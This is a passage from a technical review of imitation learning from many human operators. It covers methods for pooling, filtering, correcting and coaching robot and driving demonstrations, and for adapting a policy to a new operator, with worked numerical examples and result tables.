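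But the bonus doesn't specify what the code should mean. Suppose nine drivers in ten pass on the left, and half of all drivers are fast and half slow. Li and colleagues fix the number of codes and their frequencies before training, and in the overtaking test the two codes were equally common. If the policy always passes on the left under one code, it must pass on the left four times in five under the other to match the drivers overall. The code is then hard to infer from the policy's behaviour, and the bonus is only about 0.07. If the codes instead stand for fast and slow, the bonus can reach 0.69. Training would therefore favour using the codes for speed, which is also easy for $Q$ to detect because the car's velocity is one of its inputs.

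The code could equally represent expertise, which Li and colleagues list among the hidden differences between demonstrators. If half the drivers are novices, a policy that draws its code at random may drive like a novice half the time.

The codes that $Q$ assigns may also reflect starting position. During training, the simulator chooses the start independently of the code. But when a researcher uses $Q$ to sort human demonstrations, $Q$ also receives the car's surroundings, so it may group drivers by the lane they started in, even if they would all have made the same choice from the same lane. To find out what a code means, researchers need demonstrations in which speed, skill and starting position vary independently of the route.

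### Pooling only where operators agree

A learner can also avoid inferring rewards. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) assume that operators care about several objectives, such as speed and safety, and that each operator makes the best possible trade-off for some set of priorities. No available policy could then improve on an operator's policy in one objective without doing worse in another. Policies with this property form the *Pareto front*.

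Pooling can take a policy off the front, as a one-state example shows:

| Action | Speed score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.83 | 0.83 |

One operator always chooses "fast" and the other always chooses "safe". A policy cloned from equal amounts of their data chooses each half of the time and averages 0.5 on both objectives. This makes it safer than one operator and faster than the other. Always choosing "balanced" would be better on both objectives, but neither operator demonstrated it. More of the same data doesn't help, because the policy has already learned the mixture perfectly.

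Sheebaelhamd and colleagues keep the operators' data apart only where they conflict:

1. The algorithm finds every state in which two operators took different actions.
2. It puts the recordings from all the other states into a common set.
3. It trains one policy for each operator, using the common set and all of that operator's own recordings.

In one test maze, two experts climb the same corridor, where every step has a 10% chance of ending the run. At the top, one turns left for a gem and the other turns right for gold. The algorithm can pool their data in the corridor and separate it at the fork. A policy trained on all the data without separating it hesitates at the fork, and each extra step there carries another 10% chance of ending the run.

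For operator $\ell$, the guarantee is that no policy can beat the learned one by more than $\varepsilon_\ell$ on every objective, where

$$\varepsilon_\ell = \frac{1}{e(1-\gamma)^2}\left(C_\ell\,\frac{S_{\text{same}}}{N} + \frac{S_{\text{diff}}}{N_\ell}\right).$$

Here $S_{\text{same}}$ is the number of states in which all operators act alike, and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the number in which they don't. The dataset has $N$ recorded actions, $N_\ell$ of them from this operator. The factor $\gamma$, just below 1, sets how much later rewards count. $C_\ell$ is the largest ratio, across states, of how often this operator visits a state to how often that state appears in the pooled data.

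Suppose ten operators each record 1,000 actions, visit the same states equally often, and agree in 90 of 100 states. The bracket is $90/10{,}000 + 10/1{,}000 = 0.019$. Training on one operator's data alone would give $100/1{,}000 = 0.1$, about five times as much. But if an operator often visits a shared state that the others never reach, $C_\ell$ rises to 10 and the advantage disappears. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to recorded data can do much better in general.

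The guarantee assumes a finite list of states and actions and operators who never make mistakes, and human operators would fit these assumptions poorly. Suppose two operators agree on the right action in some state and each records it 100 times, with a 1% chance of a slip each time. The chance of at least one slip is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, and a single slip is enough for the algorithm to treat the state as a conflict. With human recordings, the algorithm could pool very little data.

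The standard algorithm also needs each demonstration labeled with its operator. Another version infers the labels by linking conflicting actions that occur in the same demonstration. If one demonstration includes a left turn at the first fork and a right turn at the second, both choices probably belong to the same operator. With three or more operators, this version requires each operator to act differently from all the others in every conflict state. It would also be less reliable when operators change strategy partway through, as 19 of the 126 airline pilots did, because one such demonstration could link two strategies.

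For continuous controls, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues offer a version without a guarantee. It borrows another operator's action if both the state and the action are close enough to ones the first operator recorded. In a simulated drone task, borrowing more freely helped when data were scarce and hurt when they were plentiful, much as the simple averaging model of pooling would suggest. The algorithm set the threshold for closeness using the experts' exact control rules, which nobody has for a person. All the experts were programs, so the method still needs a test on human demonstrations.

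### Strategy, preference or error?

These methods make different assumptions about what operators share. MSRD assumes a common task, while Sheebaelhamd and colleagues allow operators to have different priorities but assume they make no mistakes. Choosing between such assumptions is hard because the same behavior can have several explanations. Consider the driver who settles three seconds behind the car in front. The gap is a strategy if the driver wants the same safe and punctual trip as everyone else and has learned to make it this way. It is a preference if the driver dislikes being close to other cars and accepts a later arrival to avoid it. It is an error if the driver wants a one-second gap but misjudges distances.

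The recordings can be identical. A driver who prefers three seconds accelerates at $0.5(h-3)$. Now take a driver who prefers one second but sees every gap as two seconds shorter than it is:

$$0.5\,\big((h-2)-1\big) = 0.5\,(h-3).$$

More recordings of the same kind of driving can't show whether a driver leaves a large gap because they misjudge distance or because they like the extra space. This makes no difference for predicting the driver on similar roads, but it matters in the partner test, because an assistant that closes the gap would help the first driver and annoy the second.

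Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour, and prove that for any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. For example, a driver who never crashes could be a good planner who wants to avoid crashes, or a bad planner who wants to crash and always fails.

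Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second driver, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra instructions. Watching the person in more environments may not help either. A learner has to make assumptions about how people plan that it can't get from observation. There is still some hope, since people judge one another's goals every day and often agree, presumably because they share such assumptions.

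A learner has a much better chance of identifying the reward if the model of planning is fixed. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing behaviour in two suitably different environments is typically enough to determine the reward, up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which several experts in different environments reveal a reward that they share. These results assume a common reward, so they can't establish that operators have one, but they do suggest a check. If no single reward fits every operator's behaviour, either the operators have different rewards or the model of planning is wrong.

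Another option is to assume a limit on people's errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires the researcher to declare how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible result. The method then keeps every reward that is consistent with all the limits. Suppose one driver keeps a headway of one second and another keeps three. The shared reward favours some ideal headway $r$, and a driver at headway $h$ falls short of the best result by $(h-r)^2$. If each driver may fall short by at most 1, the only possible ideal is two seconds, which neither driver uses. With a limit of 4, any ideal from one to three seconds fits, and with a limit of 0.5 none does. The inferred reward therefore depends heavily on the declared limits, though some methods estimate operators' expertise from the data instead.

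Operators with the same reward may also differ in how far ahead they plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) modelled 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The model gave everyone in a task the same reward but let planning depth change from moment to moment. It predicted the exact action 64.7% of the time in the crossing task and 71.8% in the overtaking task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Behavioural cloning, which infers no reward, did better, at 68.9% and 79.4%, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that a model has found people's real goals. The test held out road layouts and traffic scenarios but not people, so it doesn't show whether the shared reward would suit a new operator.

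Experiments that change the situation could distinguish the three explanations of the driver's three-second gap. An experimenter might show the true headway on the dashboard or, without such a display, promise a small payment for staying within 1.5 seconds:

| Explanation | True headway shown | Small payment offered |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Stays near three seconds | Moves closer |
| Preference | Stays near three seconds | Stays back unless the payment is large enough |
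| Error | Moves to about one second | Stays near three seconds, believing the gap is already small enough |

These predictions rest on assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, for example, that the driver believes the display and wants the money. These assumptions are easier to defend than the assumption that every operator shares one goal. To test planning depth, Kim, Jeong and colleagues similarly propose putting the same person under time pressure.

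A learner can also request demonstrations that target a particular uncertainty. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that a person has the same goal in the first demonstrations and in later, targeted ones, but pays attention to different things. If the driver closes the gap once someone points it out, inattention is a better explanation than preference. Asking people about their goals takes less effort but is less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

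## Is it better to filter, correct or standardise the demonstrations?

Many robotics teams change the recordings so that an ordinary policy can learn from them, instead of inferring each operator's strategy. Guo and colleagues found that an equal mixture of robomimic's Better and Worse pairs needed 13% more demonstrations than the pairs' separate values predicted, so a smaller dataset with fewer conflicts could be worth the loss of data. A team can leave out or edit some demonstrations, or coach the operators before they record any.

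### Estimating each operator's expertise

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give less weight to operators who seem to act at random. Their method, ILEED, assumes that there is one best policy $\pi^*$ and that every operator follows a noisier version of it. With $|A|$ possible actions, operator $i$ acts according to

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

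The expertise $\rho_i(s)$ ranges from 0, where the operator picks an action at random, to 1, where the operator follows the best policy. It can vary from state to state, so one operator may be better at grasping and another at inserting. ILEED requires a record of who gave each demonstration, but not ratings of the operators. It fits the best policy and each operator's expertise together by making the recorded actions as likely as possible.

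Beliaev and colleagues give a small example with three actions. In one state, the first operator chooses them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Plain cloning learns the average, which is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. ILEED can treat the first operator as the expert and give the second an expertise of 1/7:

$$\tfrac{1}{7}(0.8) + \tfrac{6}{7}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 0.4.$$

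The reverse isn't possible, because adding random actions can only make the probabilities more equal. In another state, the second operator acts less randomly, so ILEED learns from that operator instead. The same data would fit a best policy that always takes the first action, if the operators' expertise levels were 0.7 and 0.1. Beliaev and colleagues show that comparing states that require overlapping skills can rule out such alternatives.

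The method works well when its assumption holds. In a simulation with three small tasks in sequence, each of three artificial demonstrators was an expert at one task and acted almost at random on the other two. ILEED's policy scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for plain cloning.

On robomimic's Square task, the gains over cloning with memory were smaller. Success rose from 66.0% to 72.7% with the Better pair's demonstrations and from 39.3% to 46.7% with the Worse pair's, but stayed at 78.0% with demonstrations from all six operators. A method that recognises expertise should help most with the full group, which has the widest range of experience, so some of the gain with the smaller groups may have another cause.

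ILEED also has no place for two good strategies. Suppose "left" and "right" are the only actions, and one operator always passes an obstacle on the left and another always on the right. If the best policy went each way half of the time, every recorded action would have a log-likelihood of $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. ILEED can do better by making "left" the best policy and giving the second operator an expertise of 0. The average is then

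$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.5 = -0.35.$$

The resulting policy always gets past the obstacle, so it does well in the solo test. But ILEED has classified a perfectly consistent operator as random, and its policy would mispredict everyone who goes right. If most recordings went right, ILEED would instead classify the operators who go left as random. For robot arms, Beliaev and colleagues use a mixture of bell curves, which can represent both routes. Expertise changes only the widths of the curves, so ILEED still can't record which operator takes which route.

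### Scoring demonstrations by predictability

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score individual demonstrations without using operators' identities. Their score, DemInf, estimates how much each demonstration adds to the *mutual information* between states and actions,

$$I(S; A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S).$$

$H(A)$ measures how varied the actions are over the whole dataset, and $H(A \mid S)$ measures how uncertain the action remains once the state is known. A high value of $H(A) - H(A \mid S)$ means that operators act differently in different situations but much the same way in any one situation. Without the first term, a demonstration in which the robot never moved would get the best possible score.

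DemInf estimates this from nearest neighbours:

1. Two neural networks compress the states and the action chunks into short lists of numbers.
2. For each recorded step, the algorithm finds the distance $r$ to the $k$-th nearest other step. The distance between two steps is the difference between their states or between their actions, whichever is larger.
3. It counts the other steps whose states lie within $r$, giving $n_s$, and those whose actions lie within $r$, giving $n_a$.
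4. Apart from a constant, the step's score is $-h(n_s) - h(n_a)$, where $h(n) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$.
5. It averages the scores over each demonstration and drops the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

For example, suppose objects lie at positions 0 to 5 along a table, and the action is the position to which the operator first moves the robot's hand. In six recordings the hand goes straight to the object. In a seventh, the object is at 0 but the hand first goes to 5. With $k = 1$, the scores are:

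| Object at | Hand moves to | $r$ | $n_s$ | $n_a$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −3.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −3.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2.50 |
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | −4.17 |

The last recording has the worst score, −4.17, because several others have a similar state or a similar action, but none has both. The score would be the same whether the operator made a mistake or meant to approach the object from the far side.

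Hejna and colleagues score whole demonstrations rather than individual steps because some necessary steps are hard to predict. In robomimic's Square task, step scores were high while the arm moved freely and lowest around the grasp, where the exact moment the gripper closes varies. Removing the low-scoring steps would have removed many of the grasps.

Filtering with DemInf improved policies on robomimic's Can task by over 10% compared with using all the demonstrations. On Square, it was the only method tested that improved on the full dataset. Hejna and colleagues also tested two tasks on a real robot arm, making half of the demonstrations for each deliberately poor, with dropped objects, detours or jerky movements. The half that DemInf selected always gave a better policy than a random half. But on the task of putting a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better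 than training on the selected half. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this harder task needed more data, even poor data, for the policy to learn to interpret the images.

They also checked whether the filter removed demonstrations that people had labelled as worse, and it mostly did. This is weaker evidence than it seems for robomimic, where the labels are only a rough guide to how useful an operator's demonstrations are.

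Predictable behaviour can also be useless. A long pause scores highly because the action is easy to predict, so Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses first. If pauses are left in, the policy may never leave its rest pose, as happened with Cowling's.

### Smoothness and influence on success

Smoothness is easier to measure. Engineers often use jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because shaky movements tend to come from inexperience. But jerk can also be part of a strategy. Itkonen's close followers used the pedals more jerkily than the distant followers, and both groups drove safely. Among Haslbeck's airline pilots, those who kept correcting mostly stayed closer to the radio beams than those who flew smoothly to one side, so a smoothness filter would have favoured the less accurate pilots.

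A more direct score is a demonstration's effect on the policy's success. The obvious way to measure it is to train one policy with the demonstration and one without. For a dataset of 300 demonstrations, this means 300 extra training runs, each followed by enough trials to detect a small difference. Influence functions, a statistical tool, avoid this retraining by estimating the effect of leaving out one example.

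A score of this kind could keep a jerky demonstration that helps, but it would still depend on the rest of the dataset. If most operators pass the obstacle on the left, a demonstration that passes on the right may lower the success rate, though it could raise it in a dataset where most operators go right. The filter would then remove whichever good strategy is less common.

### Keeping the recoveries

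The flight researchers' remark that "good pilots are bad" suggests that filtering out untidy demonstrations could also remove some of the few examples of getting back on course.

DemInf doesn't necessarily do this. Suppose we add an eighth recording to the table, in which the object has been knocked to position 10 and the operator reaches for it there. It scores −2.50, equal to the best score, because the action still follows from the state. Recoveries are more likely to score badly when operators recover in different ways, because the actions are then harder to predict.

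*I3L* (Ai, Luey et al., 2026) provides some evidence of how valuable recoveries can be. An operator watches the policy control a robot and takes over when it is about to fail. The researchers add the recorded takeovers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. On eight tasks, they compared 100 extra demonstrations with 100 of these supervised runs, collected over four rounds. The original policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Extra demonstrations raised this to 58.3%, and corrections raised it to 93.9%. In one simulated task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while corrections raised it to 90.0%.

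These corrections were probably more useful than recoveries that occur by chance in ordinary demonstrations, because operators aimed them at the policy's own failures. Still, the results are a good reason not to discard recoveries just because they look unusual.

Ai and colleagues also found filtering essential in a simulated task of picking and placing strawberries. Their best method kept the original demonstrations and the takeovers but dropped the steps that the policy had performed by itself. It succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 10.8% for training on everything. In the fridge task, the success rates were 90.0% and 88.0%, respectively. The system had recorded who was in control at each step, so there was no need to infer which steps were good from how they looked.

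### Removing differences in speed

Editing a demonstration can remove a conflict without losing the rest of the recording. Shi and colleagues want to remove differences in speed but keep differences in path. They rejected making every movement equally fast, because that would spoil tasks such as inserting a plug, which needs a slow final stage, or pouring, which needs a pause. They also rejected stretching or shortening whole demonstrations to the same length, because two operators who take equally long may be fast and slow at different stages.

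Their *action-rate model* instead predicts how fast people typically move in a given situation. It works as follows:

1. For each recorded chunk of $T$ actions, the researchers measure how far the robot's hand moves in total.
2. They train a neural network to predict this amount from the camera images alone. Because the network uses squared error and doesn't know who the operator is, it learns roughly the average for similar images.
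3. For each training example, they find the number of recorded actions, $L$, that comes closest to the predicted amount of movement. They restrict $L$ to between $0.5T$ and $1.5T$ in case the prediction is poor.
4. They stretch or compress those $L$ actions to fill a chunk of the usual length $T$, and train the policy on the result.

In the earlier example, two operators reach for a can 30 centimetres away, one at 30 centimetres per second and the other at 10. Averaging their one-second chunks moves the hand 20 centimetres and leaves the gripper half closed. The fast operator covers 20 centimetres in two thirds of a second, so the method stretches that part to a full second. The slow operator would need two seconds, but the limit allows only one and a half, which gives 15 centimetres. The edited chunks still differ by 5 centimetres, but the gripper is open in both, so their average moves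 the hand 17.5 centimetres with the gripper open.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on real robots with four tasks. They first trained a large model on about 100,000 varied demonstrations and then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the four tasks. The scores give partial credit for completing part of a task:

| Speed differences removed in | Pouring water | Folding shorts | Making a sandwich | Wiping a table | Average |
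|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phase | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Pre-training only | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Both phases | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Without the method, the model needed 250,000 pre-training demonstrations to reach 0.53, so Shi and colleagues equate the gain with 2.5 times as much data. This equivalence is rough because the average scores have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04 and rise slowly with more data. An error of 0.03 in the score could change the multiple by a factor of about 1.6 or more.

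The benefit was larger with little fine-tuning data. With 15 demonstrations per task, removing speed differences raised the score from 0.35 to 0.52 for making a sandwich and from 0.38 to 0.53 for wiping a table. On both tasks, 60 edited demonstrations produced better results than 120 unedited ones.

The method doesn't use operators' identities, so it removes differences in speed between one person's demonstrations as well as between people. The gain therefore doesn't measure how much harm mixing operators does. The edited movements can also be faster than anything the robot did during recording, so its controller must be accurate enough to execute them. Shi and colleagues say the method doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the strategy. It would also be a poor choice for predicting operators, because pace is one of the more consistent ways they differ.

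### Coaching operators to match an existing policy

Gandhi and colleagues try to prevent conflicts during recording. They train a base policy on one operator's demonstrations, then measure how well each new action fits it. The base policy consists of five networks trained on the same data. If their predictions for a state differ by less than a threshold $\eta$, the state counts as familiar, and the action's compatibility is

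$$M = 1 - \min\left(\frac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s) - a)^2}{\lambda},\ 1\right).$$

In an unfamiliar state, $M$ is 1 whatever the operator does. For Square, Gandhi and colleagues set $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. If the base policy predicts an action of 0.1 in a familiar state and the operator chooses 0.5, $M$ is $1 - 0.16/0.4 = 0.6$. If the operator chooses −0.7, $M$ is 0 because the squared difference of 0.64 exceeds $\lambda$.

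They first used this measure as a filter on finished recordings. In three simulated tasks, they added each new operator's demonstrations to the base operator's, with and without filtering. The results for the operator who fitted worst in each task show how far filtering can repair the damage:

| Task | Base policy | New demonstrations added | New demonstrations filtered, then added |
|---|---|---|---|
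| Square nut | 38.7% | 27.3% | 37.3% |
| Round nut | 13.3% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| Hammer in a drawer | 24.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

For the two nut tasks, filtering undid nearly all of the harm but gave no improvement over the base policy. In the hammer task it didn't help, even though the operator had added only five demonstrations to the original 25. Filtering was more useful with operators who were already well matched. With the best-matched operator for Square, it raised success from 54.3% to 61.0%.

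The same measure can guide an operator during recording. Before starting, the operator watches five examples in the base operator's style. While the operator records, a light shows green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the steps have a compatibility of zero, the system rejects the demonstration. It then replays the three worst parts next to a base demonstration from similar states, and the operator tries again.

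Gandhi and colleagues tested this with 16 people on the round nut, four on the hammer, and four on a real robot arm that had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate:

| Task | Base policy | Uncoached | Uncoached, filtered | Coached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg | 60% | 30% | not tested | 85% |

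Coaching did better than filtering in both tasks that allow a comparison, which makes sense because a filter can only remove incompatible actions, while a coached operator replaces them with useful ones. In the egg task, coaching changed how people tilted the pan. The base operator tilted it forwards, but some uncoached people tilted it sideways. One policy trained on both kinds of demonstration moved sideways and forwards and then failed.

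Practice may explain part of the improvement with coaching, because everyone in the hammer and egg tasks recorded first without coaching and then with it. The results also varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points in the hammer task both with and without coaching. Coached operators may also need more attempts to record the same number of accepted demonstrations.

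A more basic objection is that the system treats the first operator's way as the correct one. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, if the first operator pours cereal before milk, the system guides everyone else to do the same, whatever they prefer. It could also make a poor habit permanent, because in familiar states it treats a better action the same as a worse one. A team should therefore choose the first operator with care. A style that others find easy to copy may be more useful than a slightly faster one.

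### Changing what operators see

Teams can also influence demonstrations without telling anyone how to do the task. In October 2026, *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* reported on PointHand, a display that replaces the picture of a robot hand with points at its joints and fingertips. The points block less of the view. Each of the 18 novices used one of three displays for 100 attempts at putting a mug in a box:

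| Display | Successful attempts out of 600 | Policy given a 3D scan | Policy given the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic hand | 320 | 47.6% | 56.3% |
| All points highlighted | 352 | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Thumb and index finger highlighted | 441 | 46.3% | 57.3% |

The last two columns give the policies' success within 400 steps. All the policies trained on 100 demonstrations, so they don't benefit from the extra successes that the third display produced. In practice a team would use those too.

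Novices who saw only the thumb and index finger highlighted also repeated their movements most consistently on four of five measures, including jerk. A filter based on consistency would therefore have ranked their demonstrations highest, even for the policy given a 3D scan, which performed worst when trained on them.

The display may have made each novice more consistent without making the novices more alike. The consistency measures compare a person's attempts only with that person's other attempts, so two people could both improve on them while using different strategies. Only six people used each display, and their success rates varied widely. The highlighted points also became brighter near the mug, while the realistic hand did not, so this extra cue may explain some of the benefit.

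### Three operators correcting a policy

Another way to make operators' contributions more alike is to let the policy do most of the task and have operators record only the parts where they have to step in. Also in October 2026, Ai and colleagues studied three people with different amounts of teleoperation experience as they corrected a policy for hanging a mug on a rack. Each person supervised 25 runs in each of three rounds, with retraining between rounds.

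The researchers measured the share of the running time during which each operator was in control, counting all rounds so far:

| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% |

These totals understate the change because they include the first round. If all three rounds lasted equally long, the shares in the last two averaged about 10%, 13% and 14%. The operators needed very different amounts of intervention at first, but similar amounts later.

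This is encouraging for teams with operators of mixed experience, but it leaves the main question about transfer open. The study followed each operator's corrections separately. It didn't test a policy trained on all three operators' corrections, or one corrected by one operator and supervised by another. Interventions can also fall because an operator gets used to the policy's behaviour and becomes more willing to let it continue. If that happened, a new operator might intervene much more often in the partner test.

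### What uniform data leave out

For a team that wants one policy to do a task reliably, this evidence favours acting while data is still being collected. Gandhi and colleagues got better results from coaching than from filtering, and Ai and colleagues got better results from corrections than from further demonstrations. If the recordings already exist and speed doesn't matter for the task, removing speed differences keeps more of the data than filtering does. Filtering makes most sense when there is plenty of data and the poor demonstrations are easy to identify.

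The same choices can make a policy worse at predicting new people. Return to the example in which operators' personal deviations have a variance of $U = 4$ and their random inconsistency has a variance of $E = 1$. A policy trained on ten ordinary operators has an expected squared error of 5.4 on a new one. Now suppose coaching makes all ten copy the first operator perfectly. The dataset still has ten names in it, but it contains only one person's deviation. The expected error on a new, uncoached operator is

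$$E + 2U = 9,$$

the same as for a policy trained on one person.

Testing the policy on a held-out operator from this dataset would not reveal the problem. That operator has learned to act like the other nine, so the policy's expected error would be only about 1. To find out how well the policy predicts ordinary people, the team would have to record some operators without coaching them.

Filtering and speed correction are easier to reverse than coaching. A team that keeps the original recordings, labelled by operator, can train one policy on the filtered and corrected data and another on all the originals. If coaching has led every operator to tilt the pan forwards, the team has no recordings of the sideways tilt that some would otherwise have used.

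## How can a policy adapt to an operator it has not met?

Recording more operators can't lower a policy's error on a new operator below a certain level, because the policy still has no information about how that person differs from the rest. It can get this information by observing the person's actions. A few may be enough to identify the person's strategy, provided it is a known one.

### Updating a guess about the operator

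If half of the training drivers in the earlier example prefer a headway of one second and half prefer three, the policy starts by giving each strategy a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. The policy then observes a new driver at a headway of two seconds, where a close follower accelerates at 0.5 m/s² on average and a distant follower brakes at 0.5 m/s² on average. In this example, single actions follow a bell curve around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s².

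Under Bayes' rule, each observed action $a$ changes the odds that the driver is a close follower:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{p(a \mid \text{close})}{p(a \mid \text{distant})}.$$

At this headway the fraction equals $e^{4a}$. Three actions then give:

| Observed acceleration | Odds of a close follower | Probability | Predicted next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
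| +0.3 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% | +0.27 |
| −0.1 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% | +0.19 |
| +0.6 | 24.5 to 1 | 96% | +0.46 |

The prediction weights each strategy's average action by that strategy's probability. After three actions, the prediction is close to the 0.5 m/s² of a true close follower.

A policy that shares the pedals also has to decide when to act on its guess. Suppose closing the gap scores 1 if the driver wants that and −4 if the driver wants distance, while waiting scores 0. Closing the gap then has a positive expected score only when the probability that the driver wants it closed is above 80%. The policy should wait after the first two actions and close the gap after the third. Closing it after the first would have lost about 0.15 units on average.

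The calculation treats each recorded action as separate evidence, but several recorded actions often come from the same decision. A computer that logs ten readings a second may record one press of the pedal ten times. If all ten readings are +0.3, the odds rise to about 163,000 to 1, even though the operator made only one decision.

A new driver who prefers five seconds, a strategy missing from the training data, brakes at 1.5 m/s² each time. After three such actions, the odds are about 66 million to 1 in favour of a distant follower, and the policy predicts braking at only 0.5 m/s². More observations increase these odds without improving the prediction, because Bayes' rule compares the two known strategies only with each other.

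One remedy is to add a third possibility, "someone else", with a prior of 5%, under which every acceleration from −3 to +3 is equally likely. Each hard braking action is then about 1.5 times as likely under "someone else" as under the distant follower, and after six such actions "someone else" is the more likely explanation. This is good reason to distrust the policy's prediction, but it doesn't show what the driver will do next.

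On average, the actions of a driver who prefers two seconds favour neither strategy, so the policy's estimate depends on random inconsistency in those actions. After three actions, the policy will assign more than 97% probability to one of the two strategies about a third of the time, though both are wrong for this driver.

Treating the difference between people as a quantity instead of a choice between types avoids this. Let operators' deviations have variance $U$ and their inconsistency variance $E$, as before, and suppose the policy already knows the rule they share. After $n$ actions from a new person, the best prediction is a compromise between the group's average and the person's own, with an expected squared error of

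$$E + \frac{1}{1/U + n/E}.$$

With $U = 4$ and $E = 1$, the error falls from 5 to 1.8 after one action and to 1.1 after ten. This assumes that the person deviates in the same way in every state.

A policy that ignores the group and copies the person's average action has an error of $E + E/n$. This is better than not adapting only if $n$ is greater than $E/U$. If people differ little ($U = 0.1$, with $E = 1$), copying is worse than not adapting until the policy has seen ten actions.

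### Blending known strategies

A driver who prefers two seconds is easy to represent as a half-and-half blend of the other two. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, use this idea in a method called FLAIR. It extends MSRD, which splits a reward into a shared part and a part for each strategy, to the case where people arrive one at a time and nobody labels their strategies:

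1. FLAIR receives a demonstration from a new person.
2. It draws many random sets of weights for the policies it already has. Each set gives a blended action $\sum_j w_j a_j$, where the weights $w_j$ are never negative and add up to 1.
3. It runs the blends in simulation and keeps the one whose visited states most resemble the demonstration.
4. If the resemblance is close enough, it adopts that blend.
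5. Otherwise it trains a new policy on the demonstration, and adds this policy to its collection only if it fits better than the blend.

No blend of one and three seconds gives five, so FLAIR would train a new policy for the five-second driver. Blending also averages actions, which could steer a robot into an obstacle that some people pass on the left and others on the right. FLAIR reduces this risk by running each blend before adopting it.

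In three simulated tasks with ten demonstrations each, FLAIR kept between three and six strategies on average. Finding a blend of them took 78% fewer practice runs than training a policy that fitted equally well. The benefit was mostly in task performance. The policies earned 57% more reward than the best alternative, but they resembled the demonstrations only about 4% more closely than policies from plain adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

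In a test with 100 demonstrations, FLAIR needed only 17, 10 and 6 strategies in the three tasks. This result is less impressive than it sounds because Chen and colleagues generated 95 of the demonstrations by blending five policies, which is the kind of variety FLAIR assumes.

They also tried it with people. One person taught a robot arm four table-tennis strokes, and 28 others then guided the arm through their own preferred stroke five times. Each of the 28 watched three versions of the robot in random order and rated them:

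| Policy | Doing the task | Matching the person's stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Best blend | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Deliberately poor blend | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |

The policy trained from scratch matched people's strokes fairly well but seemed worse at table tennis, as one might expect after five demonstrations. These are opinions, not counts of returned balls. Chen and colleagues warn that FLAIR may work less well if its first few demonstrators are too alike, because the blends then cover a narrow range of strategies and the shared reward includes the demonstrators' habits.

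### Preparing for strategies nobody recorded

A policy can also learn a range of strategies in advance, including some that no one demonstrated. *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* (Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues, 2025) does this with Guided Strategy Discovery (GSD), which builds on InfoGAIL. In InfoGAIL, a code selects the policy's strategy, and training rewards the policy when the code can be inferred from its behaviour.

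Policies can make codes recognisable in useless ways. In a small test maze, all the demonstrations start and finish at the same points but cross the middle at different heights. Many of InfoGAIL's paths bunched together or strayed without any pattern. When the researchers required similar situations to have similar codes, the paths spread out evenly, but they no longer headed reliably for the goal.

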